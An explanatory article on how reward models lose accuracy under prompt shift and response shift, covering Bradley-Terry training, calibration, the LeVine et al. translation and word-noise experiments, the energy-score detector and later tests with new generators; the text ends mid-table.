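# Reward model failure on new prompts and on responses from new generators

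## Reward models and the two parts of their input

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Training a language model takes many more judgments than people can provide, so developers train a reward model on a limited set of human comparisons between responses and use its scores in place of further human judgments. The practice became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT.

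A reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, and either can differ from the training data. Users may ask about subjects that the training prompts didn't cover, or the responses may come from a newer language model and differ from the training responses in length, layout and phrasing. Both changes can make scores unreliable, but they have different remedies. Developers can address unfamiliar prompts by adding a wider range of questions to the training data, and unfamiliar responses by adding new samples from the models that write them. It is therefore useful to know which change reduces accuracy more, though comparing them requires careful definitions.

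### Training on comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that an annotator chose and a response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. The annotator may be a person or another language model. To turn such comparisons into scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired contests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the result in a few lines. Suppose each response has a hidden strength, a positive number s. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is s₁ / (s₁ + s₂). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, s = e^r, divide top and bottom by s₁, and the chance becomes

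P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, converts a gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then lowers the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.13 for a pair ranked in the right order with a gap of 2, and 0.69 for a tie. It rises to 2.13 when the gap of 2 is in the wrong direction, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

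The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning on its own. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt also cancels. This affects how much reward models use the prompt.

Preference datasets can also contain far fewer prompts than pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs that share a prompt are so similar that the reward model overfit when the developers shuffled them into the dataset, so they kept all pairs from one prompt in the same training batch.

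*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of reward model scores into policy training, inference and data selection. In policy training, a language model (the policy) writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model. At inference, the simplest use is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In data selection, the reward model ranks newly written responses, and developers train on the rankings as if annotators had supplied them. In all three uses, the reward model may score text from a language model that did not exist when the annotators made their comparisons.

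Reward models come in several forms. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a score. An implicit reward model has no such layer; its score comes from the probabilities that a preference-trained language model π assigns to the response, compared with those of a reference model π_ref, usually the model from which training began:

r(x, y) = β · ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], with β a fixed positive number.

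Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and produces an implicit reward model as a by-product. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that developers can build a separate reward model and an implicit one from the same language model, data and loss, so that the two differ only in how they compute the score. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, most often in mathematics, where a correct final answer can follow from a faulty argument. A judge is a language model that receives written instructions, a prompt and two responses, and generates a verdict on which response is better.

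### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

A reward model's accuracy is the share of response pairs in which it scores the truly better response higher. In practice, "truly better" means better according to the annotators. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer, so a model that gives every response the same score has 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

Confidence captures the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards, which accuracy ignores. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) treats the two responses as two classes and defines confidence as the larger of the two Bradley-Terry probabilities. This equals σ of the absolute gap, so it is never below 50%. A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it should correctly rank about 80% of the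 pairs on which it has 80% confidence.

No single pair has a record, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups pairs by confidence. LeVine and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. In each bin one takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy, weights it by the bin's share of all pairs, and adds up the results:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) · |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|.

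Here is the calculation for ten invented pairs. The seven bins without any pairs contribute nothing.

| Confidence bin | Confidence of each pair | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Distance × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.55 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.00 × 0.4 = 0.00 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.95 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

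The ECE is 0.17. Over the whole set, mean confidence (0.79) and accuracy (0.80) are nearly equal because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets overconfidence in the highest. Comparing confidence with accuracy in each bin shows both errors.

Accuracy and calibration can change independently. Doubling every score keeps each pair in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, but a confidence of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) rises to 90% (odds of 9 to 1). Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only the right order for later optimization, since any monotonic transformation of the true reward will work. That holds exactly for best-of-n selection, because the top response stays the same. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, scale matters because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's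 weight. A low ECE doesn't show that a reward model is useful, since one that ranks at random with 50% confidence throughout has an ECE near zero.

### Changing the prompts and changing the responses

Let p(x) be the probability that prompt x turns up, and μ(y|x) the probability that the generator, the language model that writes the responses, answers x with y. A test example then has the distribution

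p(x) · μ(y|x).

A comparison uses two responses to the same x, both drawn in this way. If two generators supplied the pair, μ stands for its joint distribution. Prompt shift is a change in p. Response shift is a change in μ while p stays the same. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same definitions to test the two shifts separately in an experiment.

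Prompt shift can happen when a company trains a reward model on customer-service questions and later applies it to legal ones, when a product launches in a new country, or when users start asking a chatbot to plan holidays. Lin and colleagues give the example of iterative DPO, in which a reward model trained on one set of prompts labels responses to a different set in each new round. Response shift happens whenever someone changes the generator, and it happens gradually during reinforcement learning because every policy update changes what the policy writes. Model families also differ in style when answering the same questions. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe that on mathematics Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured steps, while Qwen models write at greater length.

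Besides the prompt and the response, a third factor is the rule that decides which response is better. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the relation of labels to inputs concept shift. *ShapShift* (2026), a paper on explaining how shifts affect predictions, uses these terms in its overview of earlier methods. A reward model's input is the prompt and the response together, so prompt shift and response shift are both covariate shifts. If a new group of annotators has different tastes, that is concept shift. A comparison of prompt shift with response shift has to hold the labeling rule constant.

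### Dividing a rise in error between the two

Let E(p, μ) be the reward model's error rate, one minus accuracy, on prompts from p with responses from μ. The subscript 0 marks the training conditions and 1 the test conditions. If both parts have changed, the total rise in error splits exactly into two terms:

E(p₁, μ₁) − E(p₀, μ₀) = [E(p₁, μ₀) − E(p₀, μ₀)] + [E(p₁, μ₁) − E(p₁, μ₀)].

The first bracket is the prompt term and the second the response term. This version changes the prompts first. Changing the responses first is equally valid:

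E(p₁, μ₁) − E(p₀, μ₀) = [E(p₀, μ₁) − E(p₀, μ₀)] + [E(p₁, μ₁) − E(p₀, μ₁)].

Here the response term comes first and the prompt term second. The totals agree, but the terms need not. Take an invented reward model with these error rates:

| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 20% | 25% |
| Mathematics problems | 30% | 45% |

Suppose that 80% of the old prompts are everyday questions and 20% are mathematics, and that the new prompts reverse these proportions. The reward model's error rate is 22% with old prompts and the old generator, and 41% with new prompts and the new generator, a rise of 19 points. It is 28% with new prompts and the old generator, and 29% with old prompts and the new generator. If the prompts change first, they account for 6 points of the rise and the responses for 13. If the responses change first, they account for 7 points and the prompts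 for 12. The same reward model and data can therefore support attributing most of the rise to either the prompts or the responses, depending on which changes first.

The 6-point discrepancy arises because the new generator does more damage on mathematics (15 points) than on everyday questions (5 points). In general, with e(x, μ) for the error rate on prompt x, the response term measured on the new prompts exceeds the one measured on the old prompts by

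Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] · [e(x, μ₁) − e(x, μ₀)], summed over all prompts x.

This is zero if changing the generator reduces the reward model's performance by the same amount on every prompt. It grows when the new prompts tend to be those on which the new generator's responses are hardest to score, as they would if a company adopted a stronger language model to serve harder requests.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem for prediction models in general. It treats each component distribution as a player in a cooperative game and assigns it its Shapley value, the average of its contribution over all orders in which the players could join. With two components, this is the mean over the two orders, which in the example gives 9 points for prompts and 10 for responses. The average is a fair convention, but it hides the interaction between the components.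 A developer who has already settled on a new generator would rather know how much it lowers the reward model's performance on the prompts it will receive.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the split depends on how one factors the distribution. In their example, a linear model's error rises by the same amount under two accounts of how the data arose, but a different variable causes the rise in each. They therefore require knowledge of the mechanism that produces the data. For reward models, this mechanism is clear because the prompt exists before the generator answers it, and the factorization p(x) · μ(y|x) follows that order.

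Both splits also use a mixed condition, such as new prompts with the old generator, that may not exist in any dataset. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) studies this problem in tabular data. In one example, a model that predicts employment has 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. One can compare how demographics relate to employment in the two states only for kinds of people who live in both. The method therefore uses a shared distribution, concentrated on cases common to both states, and splits the change in accuracy into three terms. The first is the effect of moving from the training cases to the shared cases, the second is the effect of the changed relation on the shared cases, and the third is the effect of moving from the shared cases to the target cases.

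Open-ended prompts seldom recur word for word, so two prompt collections barely overlap unless one groups prompts into broader categories. With language models, unlike with employment records, an experimenter can also create the missing condition by running the old generator on the new prompts and collecting judgments of its responses. This is not possible if the old generator is no longer available or if people wrote the original responses. The new judgments have to follow the same standard as the old ones.

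### Three tests that share the name of prompt shift

Researchers use "prompt shift" and related terms for three different tests. One of them alters the text of a prompt but keeps the responses written for the original. LeVine and colleagues do this by translating prompts or replacing words in them at random. Because the responses stay the same, any change in accuracy must come from the prompt text. But the test distribution is not p₁(x) · μ₀(y|x), because the responses were written for the original prompt rather than the altered one. A generator given a French prompt would probably have answered in French, whereas the test pairs the French prompt with English responses. LeVine and colleagues also acknowledge that once noise has replaced much of the text, it is unclear whether the original preference label still holds.

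Some tests change the label on purpose. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that the order of two responses may reverse under a different prompt, and *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, is built on such reversals. Each item has four responses in different styles and a prompt tailored to each response. Paraphrases bring the total to twelve prompts. In one item, the responses define armed robbery. A request for a precise legal definition suits the terse, formal response, and a request for an explanation at a community workshop for teenagers suits the long, casual one. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the same response first for every prompt. Such a test therefore measures whether the reward model uses the prompt, unlike tests that preserve the label to measure whether unfamiliar prompt text disturbs the model's scoring.

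Another test takes its prompts from a new source. Lin and colleagues train on summaries of Reddit posts and test on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same group of labellers judged all the summaries, which guards against concept shift. This test is much closer to deployment, and each response was written for the prompt it is paired with.

The remaining test uses questions that are absent from the training set but come from the same source as the training questions, so p is unchanged. Lower accuracy on these questions reflects the finite size of the training set, which is the usual gap between training and test performance. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this "question generalization" and measures it separately from changes of generator.

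Published labels do not always distinguish these tests. The survey by Liu and colleagues uses "question OOD" (out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data) for both harder mathematics problems and LeVine and colleagues' translated prompts, although the harder problems come with new solutions and the translated prompts keep their old responses.

That difference matters because a natural prompt shift almost always changes the responses too. The generator's rule μ(y|x) can stay the same and still produce different text for different prompts. The overall distribution of responses is Σ p(x) · μ(y|x), summed over prompts, so it changes whenever p changes, except in the unusual case where the responses do not depend on the prompts. Summaries of news articles contain names, dates and institutions, while summaries of Reddit posts contain personal matters such as quarrels with flatmates. Harder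 mathematics problems lead to longer solutions with more mistakes. New sources of prompts often come with new generators as well. Lin and colleagues also test across six preference datasets, and they classify those comparisons as a mixture of shifts because both prompts and responses differ. A response shift need not change the prompts, because an experimenter can give the same prompts to another generator.

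If a reward model ignores the prompt and scores only the response, its accuracy cannot change when the prompts are altered but the responses and labels stay the same. Its accuracy may still fall steeply on questions from a new source, because those questions elicit responses unlike the ones it learned to rank. The prompt term in the decomposition would count that entire drop as harm from new prompts, even though the model's scores don't depend on the prompt.

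## The translation and word-noise experiment

LeVine and colleagues at Scale AI appear to have been the first to test one reward model with both altered prompts and altered responses. Earlier papers they cite had tested reward models on unfamiliar science questions or held-out data, without changing prompts and responses separately.

LeVine and colleagues released their paper in November 2023 and revised it until January 2024. An early version used only random changes to words, and they later added translation, which produces text that a person could plausibly have written. They concluded that the reward model was more sensitive to changes in responses than to changes in prompts.

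### The reward model and the summaries

The reward model was *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* from OpenAssistant, a project that built an open-source chatbot. According to *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, which describes a newer model of the same type, the OpenAssistant model is an explicit reward model with 435 million parameters. OpenAssistant trained it on four preference datasets, including the summaries that LeVine and colleagues used for testing. Another of the four consists of synthetic answers, and the model reached 99.88% accuracy on it. OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern in that dataset separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. A reward model can learn such a pattern without using the prompt, so this training may have made the model rely on responses more than most reward models do.

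The test data, Summarize From Feedback, come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The prompts are Reddit posts, such as a request for advice before a first date at the beach, and the responses are summaries of fewer than about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired labellers compared summaries from several sources, including the original posters and language models at different stages of training. The released dataset has 64,832 comparisons. Labellers had to prefer the summary that better conveyed the post to someone who could not read it, which is hard to judge without the post.

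Many of these comparisons are close. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. OpenAssistant reports 71.47% accuracy for its model on held-out summaries, and LeVine and colleagues measured 72.30% before making any changes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models of several sizes on the same kind of data, and accuracy rose from 65.8% at 220 million parameters to 71.4% at 3 billion and 79.5% for a still larger model. The OpenAssistant model therefore scored Reddit summaries reasonably well, though it was not the best available.

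### Translating posts and summaries

LeVine and colleagues translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original preference labels. The figures below are means over the three languages.

| Post | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.30% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.80% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
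| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.80% |

Because the experiment includes all four conditions, the total loss of 7.86 points can be split in either order. The next table shows both splits for each language, in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Language | Posts first: loss from posts | Posts first: loss from summaries | Summaries first: loss from posts | Summaries first: loss from summaries |
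|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.00 | 5.84 | 1.06 | 6.78 |
| German | 2.12 | 6.64 | 1.63 | 7.13 |
| Spanish | 1.92 | 5.06 | 1.07 | 5.91 |
| Mean | 2.01 | 5.85 | 1.25 | 6.61 |

The summaries account for 74% of the mean loss if the posts change first and 84% if the summaries change first. The order matters little because the interaction is only 0.76 points. The results are similar across the three languages, but they are not independent replications if the languages share the same underlying pairs.

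The losses look larger as a share of the model's 22.3-point margin over random guessing. Translating the posts removed 9% of that margin, translating the summaries removed 30%, and translating both removed 35%.

Translating the post into French as well as the summary lowered accuracy by another 1.25 points. The mismatch between an English post and a French summary therefore cannot be the main cause of the earlier drop, because removing it should have raised accuracy.

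A better explanation is that the model had seen little text in these languages. The documentation of the underlying language model gives little support to LeVine and colleagues' conjecture that its pre-training included multilingual text. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) describes pre-training on Wikipedia, books, news, stories and web pages, the same data used for a large earlier model. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced the earlier series, specifies the English edition of Wikipedia. He and colleagues trained a separate multilingual version on a much larger collection, but OpenAssistant's model does not appear to use that version. An accuracy of 65.69% on translated summaries is rather high for a model that had seen little text in these languages, but it may have relied on names, numbers, punctuation and relative length, which all survive translation. A reward model with a multilingual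 base might lose much less accuracy. Later studies have repeated the translation test on newer models.

Translating only the post leaves the two summaries that the labellers compared unchanged, but translating the summaries can also alter their relative quality. The translation software may improve a clumsy sentence in one or introduce a mistake into the other. A French reader might then prefer the summary that the English-speaking labeller rejected, and the reward model would be marked wrong for agreeing with the French reader.

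A rough calculation gives the size of this problem. Suppose translation reverses the true preference in a share λ of pairs, and the reward model continues to score every pair as before. If a is its original accuracy and the reversals fall evenly across pairs that it ranked correctly and incorrectly, the measured accuracy becomes

a · (1 − λ) + (1 − a) · λ = a − λ · (2a − 1).

With a = 0.723, reversals in 15% of pairs would produce the entire 6.61-point loss. Reversals in about 10% would account for the difference in harm between translated summaries and translated posts. The true thresholds are probably higher, because reversals would mostly affect close pairs, which the reward model ranks less accurately than average. Still, labeller agreement is 77%, so many pairs are close. Bilingual labellers could judge a sample of the translated summaries to determine how often reversals occur.

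### Why calibration improved with translated posts

The reward model was poorly calibrated before any translation, with an ECE of 14.53%. Translating the summaries raised the ECE, but translating the posts lowered it by 3.73 points. When the summaries were already in a foreign language, translating the posts lowered it by only 0.23 points.

The definition of ECE suggests how a reward model can become better calibrated on unfamiliar prompts. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy, and it equals that gap if the model is overconfident in every bin. If this was the case in all four conditions, mean confidence was the sum of accuracy and ECE, which gives 86.8% for the original pairs, 81.1% with translated posts, 85.7% with translated summaries and 84.2% with both.

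On this assumption, translating the posts lowered confidence by almost 6 points and accuracy by only 2, while translating the summaries lowered confidence by 1 point and accuracy by almost 7. The post would then affect the size of the score gap more than it affects which summary scores higher. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated when its scores move closer together, as long as accuracy falls less than confidence. The lower ECE is therefore not evidence that the model could use a French post as well as an English one.

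Overconfidence on translated summaries matters more in practice. If the estimate is right, a developer who monitored only the model's confidence would have seen it change by about one point while the error rate rose from 28% to 34%.

### Replacing words at random

Translation changes the text by a fixed amount. To vary the amount, LeVine and colleagues also altered words at random with a chosen probability, by inserting a random word, deleting a word or replacing one. They applied this noise at increasing rates to the posts, the summaries or both, and ran ten trials.

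In an example from LeVine and colleagues, a Reddit user wants to know whether a relationship can be fixed. At a word-noise rate of 25%, the sentence ends "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". At 75%, it ends "relationship booming be or alacrity cimetidine". They call lightly altered text near out-of-distribution and heavily altered text far out-of-distribution.

Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and it fell further when the noise was in the summaries. With light noise in the summaries, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident. With heavy noise, confidence also dropped steeply, and the ECE ended lower than on the original summaries. Ordinary classifiers tend to become worse calibrated under distribution shift, and LeVine and colleagues present this recovery in calibration as a new pattern.

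They report the pattern without tracing its cause, but the Bradley-Terry formula offers a simple possible explanation. In an invented example, the better summary scores 2 points higher than the worse one, which gives a confidence of 88%. Light noise damages the two summaries differently. If it shifts the gap by 3 in either direction with equal probability, the better summary ends up either ahead by 5 or behind by 1, with confidences of 99% and 73%. Mean confidence barely changes, at 86%, but accuracy on such pairs falls to 50%. Heavy noise turns both summaries into strings of unrelated words. If their scores are then close, confidence approaches 50% as well.

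The low ECE overstates the recovery, because the original labels may no longer hold under heavy noise. If neither summary makes sense, neither is better, so a confidence near 50% is appropriate, but the scores are useless for choosing between responses. A low ECE is therefore not evidence that the responses are similar to the reward model's training data.

Light noise preserves most of the meaning, so the labels are more trustworthy, and the model was overconfident at this noise level. Some labels can still be wrong, because deleting one important word from the better summary can make it the worse one. Such cases may account for part of the measured loss of accuracy.

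Noise in the posts had much less effect. LeVine and colleagues report that even with completely random prompts, accuracy and confidence dropped less than they expected and calibration changed little. This is stronger evidence than the translation result that reward models use the prompt very little, because a random post, unlike a translated one, should contain none of the original information for the model to compare with the summary. A later section discusses why they use the prompt so little.

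The noise rate is higher than the share of words a post loses, because an insertion leaves the original words in place. In the example at 75% noise, nine of the original 17 words remain in order, including "thoughts" and "relationship". The subject of a Reddit post may still be clear after half its words are gone. About a third of the original words would remain even in the prompts that LeVine and colleagues call completely random, if the same procedure produced them and the three alterations are equally likely.

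The base model is also an unusual choice for a test with random words. Most language models learn by predicting missing or upcoming words, but Pengcheng He and colleagues trained DeBERTaV3 to detect replaced ones. A small helper model fills in masked words with plausible guesses, and the main model learns to classify each word as original or replaced. OpenAssistant then trained the model on preferences. The random dictionary words in the noise test are much less plausible than the helper's guesses, so the model may be especially good at recognizing them. It is unclear whether that makes its scores more or less stable, but a reward model built on an ordinary chatbot could respond differently to the same noise.

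### The energy score

A developer would like to know when the inputs have moved too far from the training data for the scores to be reliable. LeVine and colleagues adapted a method for this from image classification. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from a classifier that gives an image x one score f_c(x) for each class c, such as "cat" or "truck". In its simplest form, the energy of the image is

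E(x) = −log Σ e^(f_c(x)), summed over all classes c.

The largest score dominates the sum, so an image that strongly resembles one of the classes has low energy. An image unlike any of them should have low scores for every class, and so high energy. Confidence can be high for both kinds of image because it depends only on the differences between scores. In one comparison, a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had a confidence of 1.00 on a familiar image and 0.99 on an image of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

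For a reward model, LeVine and colleagues treat the two responses as the classes:

S = −log(e^(r(x, y₁)) + e^(r(x, y₂))).

They chose this score because it needs only the reward model's outputs. Many other detectors require reading the model's internal activations or changing its training, which a company that rents a closed reward model cannot do.

Two measures describe how well such a detector works. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random shifted example has higher energy than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. The false positive rate at 95% (FPR@95) is the share of shifted examples that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar examples.

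| Translated part | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 63.11% | 71.5% |
| Summaries | 72.84% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.12% | 60.2% |

Translated summaries are easier to detect than translated posts by AUROC, but at the 95% threshold the detector accepts about seven in ten shifted pairs in both cases. (The paper's detailed results give 60.88% for French posts, which is inconsistent with the mean of 71.5% and is probably a misprint for 68.88%.) Liu and colleagues had reached a mean AUROC of 91.88% and an FPR@95 of 33.01% on images without retraining the classifier. A complete change of language is one of the most conspicuous shifts possible, so a detector that misses most translated pairs would be of little use against subtler changes. With word noise, detection improved as the noise increased and was again better for summaries than for posts.

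### What the energy score measures in a reward model

As Eisenstein and colleagues also point out, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. It still affects the energy score, which depends on the absolute level of the two scores. Adding C(x) to every score for prompt x leaves accuracy, confidence and ECE unchanged but lowers the energy of each pair by C(x). The energy score can therefore flag completely different prompts as unfamiliar for two reward models that predict preferences identically.

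It helps to rewrite the energy in terms of the mean m of the two scores and the gap d between them:

S = −m − log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)).

The term with d carries the same information as confidence, because both depend only on the size of the gap. All the additional information is in m, which the loss does not constrain. LeVine and colleagues found that energy was a better detector than confidence alone, so energy's advantage in their experiment must have come from m.

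Ordinary classifiers have the same freedom. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) point out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that adding a constant to all class scores changes the energy of an image but not the prediction. They use this freedom by adding a training objective that gives common inputs low energy. Liu and colleagues don't need this objective when they apply the score to an existing classifier. They argue that standard training already lowers the energy of familiar inputs, because it raises the score of the correct class, which dominates the sum.

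That argument only partly carries over to reward models. For each training pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down by the same amount. This widens the gap between the scores and lowers the energy, but does not directly push their mean up or down. The argument therefore supports the energy score's dependence on the gap, which duplicates confidence, but not its dependence on the mean, which made it a better detector.

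A reward model also has no equivalent of classes like "cat" and "truck". Training teaches it to give low scores to responses like the rejected ones, which are as familiar as the chosen ones. If one pair of responses has scores of 3 and 1 and another has scores of −1 and −3, confidence is 88% for both, but the energies are −3.13 and 0.87. The second pair may be two poor summaries of an ordinary post, but a threshold between the two energies would still classify it as out-of-distribution.

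The loss allows the mean of a pair's two scores to take any value, but the mean is not arbitrary in practice because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. Foreign or garbled text may share features with the responses that labellers rejected, which would lower both scores and raise the energy. This would explain why the energy score worked, and why it detects altered summaries better than altered posts. But it would also mean that the energy score detects text that the reward model scores low, and unfamiliar text can also score high. A policy trained against a reward model learns to write responses with high scores, so the energy of its pairs falls as training proceeds. By this measure the pairs appear more familiar, even if they are unlike anything in the preference data.

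Developers can remove the freedom during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which draws their mean towards zero on training pairs. They did this to make scores from different reward models comparable, but it would also give a detector a reference point, since a mean far above or below zero could indicate unfamiliar input. Stiennon and colleagues instead shift all scores by a constant so that the human-written summaries average zero. This does not help with detection, because it changes every energy by the same amount.

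It is uncertain whether OpenAssistant used such a penalty. The model's description does not specify the loss, and a commenter in *Train Code*, a discussion on the model's page, reported that the link to the training code no longer worked.

### How far the result extends

The prompt probably matters less in summarization than in other tasks. A summary restates the post, so the response contains much of the information a reward model needs about the subject. The model can detect an incoherent or vague summary without the post, though it cannot check whether the summary is faithful. In many other tasks, the response doesn't supply this information. The answer "Yes, up to twice a day" might be correct for one medicine and dangerous for another, and only the question identifies the medicine. A reward model that lost 2 points on translated Reddit posts could lose far more on translated medical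 questions.

The difference in length between posts and summaries also complicates the comparison. One mistranslated word may change the central claim of a 40-word summary, whereas a post can make the same point several times. Translating both in full, or altering the same share of words in each, therefore does not ensure that they change by the same amount, and there is no common unit for measuring the change. The energy score cannot be that unit, because it comes from the same reward model whose sensitivity is in question.

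These reservations apply more to the size of the gap than to its direction. Translating the summaries did more harm than translating the posts in all three languages, and random words also did more harm in summaries than in posts. For this model and task, there is fairly good evidence that altering the response matters more than altering the prompt. The main alternative explanation is that altering the summaries made the labels less reliable.

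The same may not hold for responses from a new generator. LeVine and colleagues altered existing summaries, so they tested no responses from a language model that was absent from the original data. A translated summary includes and omits the same facts from the post as the English version. A new language model would make its own selection of facts and its own mistakes, in English that the reward model can process easily. The accuracy loss could be smaller than with translation because the language is familiar, or larger because the summaries would differ in quality in new ways.

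## Tests with responses from other language models

Several studies have changed the generator itself, by giving familiar prompts to language models that were absent from the training data.

### Separate tests on two datasets

Lin and colleagues tested response shift with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 judges the answers. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They collected new responses to the validation prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from another 8B Llama 3 model trained with iterative DPO. GPT-4 compared the new responses under the original protocol, so the labeling rule stayed the same. For prompt shift, they used the test described earlier, from Reddit posts to news articles.

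They show the results in a chart and conclude only that the implicit reward model was less accurate than the explicit one under both shifts. A later section explains the cause that Razin and colleagues identify for this difference. The experiment was not designed to determine whether new responses or new prompts reduce accuracy more. Each shift has its own training data, test data and annotators, so a larger drop in one test could mean that its pairs are harder for any reward model to rank.

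In the same paper, Lin and colleagues also trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. An explicit Gemma-2B reward model trained on UltraFeedback had 77.7% accuracy on UltraFeedback, 74.4% on Chatbot Arena (conversations in which users voted for one of two chatbots) and 58.0% on HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset of conversations with human preferences). The drops are 3.3 and 19.7 points. But a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena itself reached only 74.1% there, so the first drop may not be due to unfamiliar data. One trained on HH-RLHF reached 70.4% on that dataset. By this standard, about 12 points of the second drop come from training on a different dataset, and the other 7 from HH-RLHF being harder to predict.

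The reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data is an imperfect standard, because that dataset has only 22,000 comparisons, while UltraFeedback has 340,000. A reward model trained on more Arena data might have done better. Still, a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without a reward model trained on the target data for comparison. The two controlled tests lack this comparison, since nobody trained a reward model on the Llama 3 responses or on the news summaries.

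The paper's best-known figures, given in its abstract, are "a mean drop in accuracy of 3% and a maximum drop of 7%" for the implicit reward model. These figures compare the implicit model with the explicit one on shifted data, across all the shifts in the study, and do not measure the harm from new responses. In the tests across datasets, which used three base models and three training sets, both types were about 77% accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points for the explicit models and about 13 for the implicit ones, and the 3% is the difference between those drops. Even the larger drops combine the effects of new prompts, new responses and new annotators.

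### Both shifts in one experiment

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of separate datasets by testing all four combinations of known and new prompts with known and new generators. They also started from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 language models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They trained on 51,200 prompts, using two of the four responses to each. The other two responses to those prompts formed the test with known prompts and known generators. Prompts left out of training, with their original responses, formed the test with new prompts and known generators.

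To test new generators, Hong and colleagues had four other language models answer both groups of prompts: Gemma-2-2B, OLMo2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They chose models from other families because many of the original generators derive from Llama 2. ArmoRM, a published reward model, labeled the training pairs and all the test responses, so the labeling rule is the same in all four conditions. "Better" therefore means only that ArmoRM gives a higher score, and any mistakes it makes on the new generators' responses count as correct labels.

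The published results use accuracy for the familiar test and Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, for the other three. The two can be put on one scale. Four responses form six pairs, and without ties

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 6,

so the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2. A τ of 0.6 corresponds to 80% accuracy. The table applies this conversion to the reward models that Hong and colleagues trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

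| Base model | Known prompts, known generators | New prompts, known generators | Known prompts, new generators | New prompts, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
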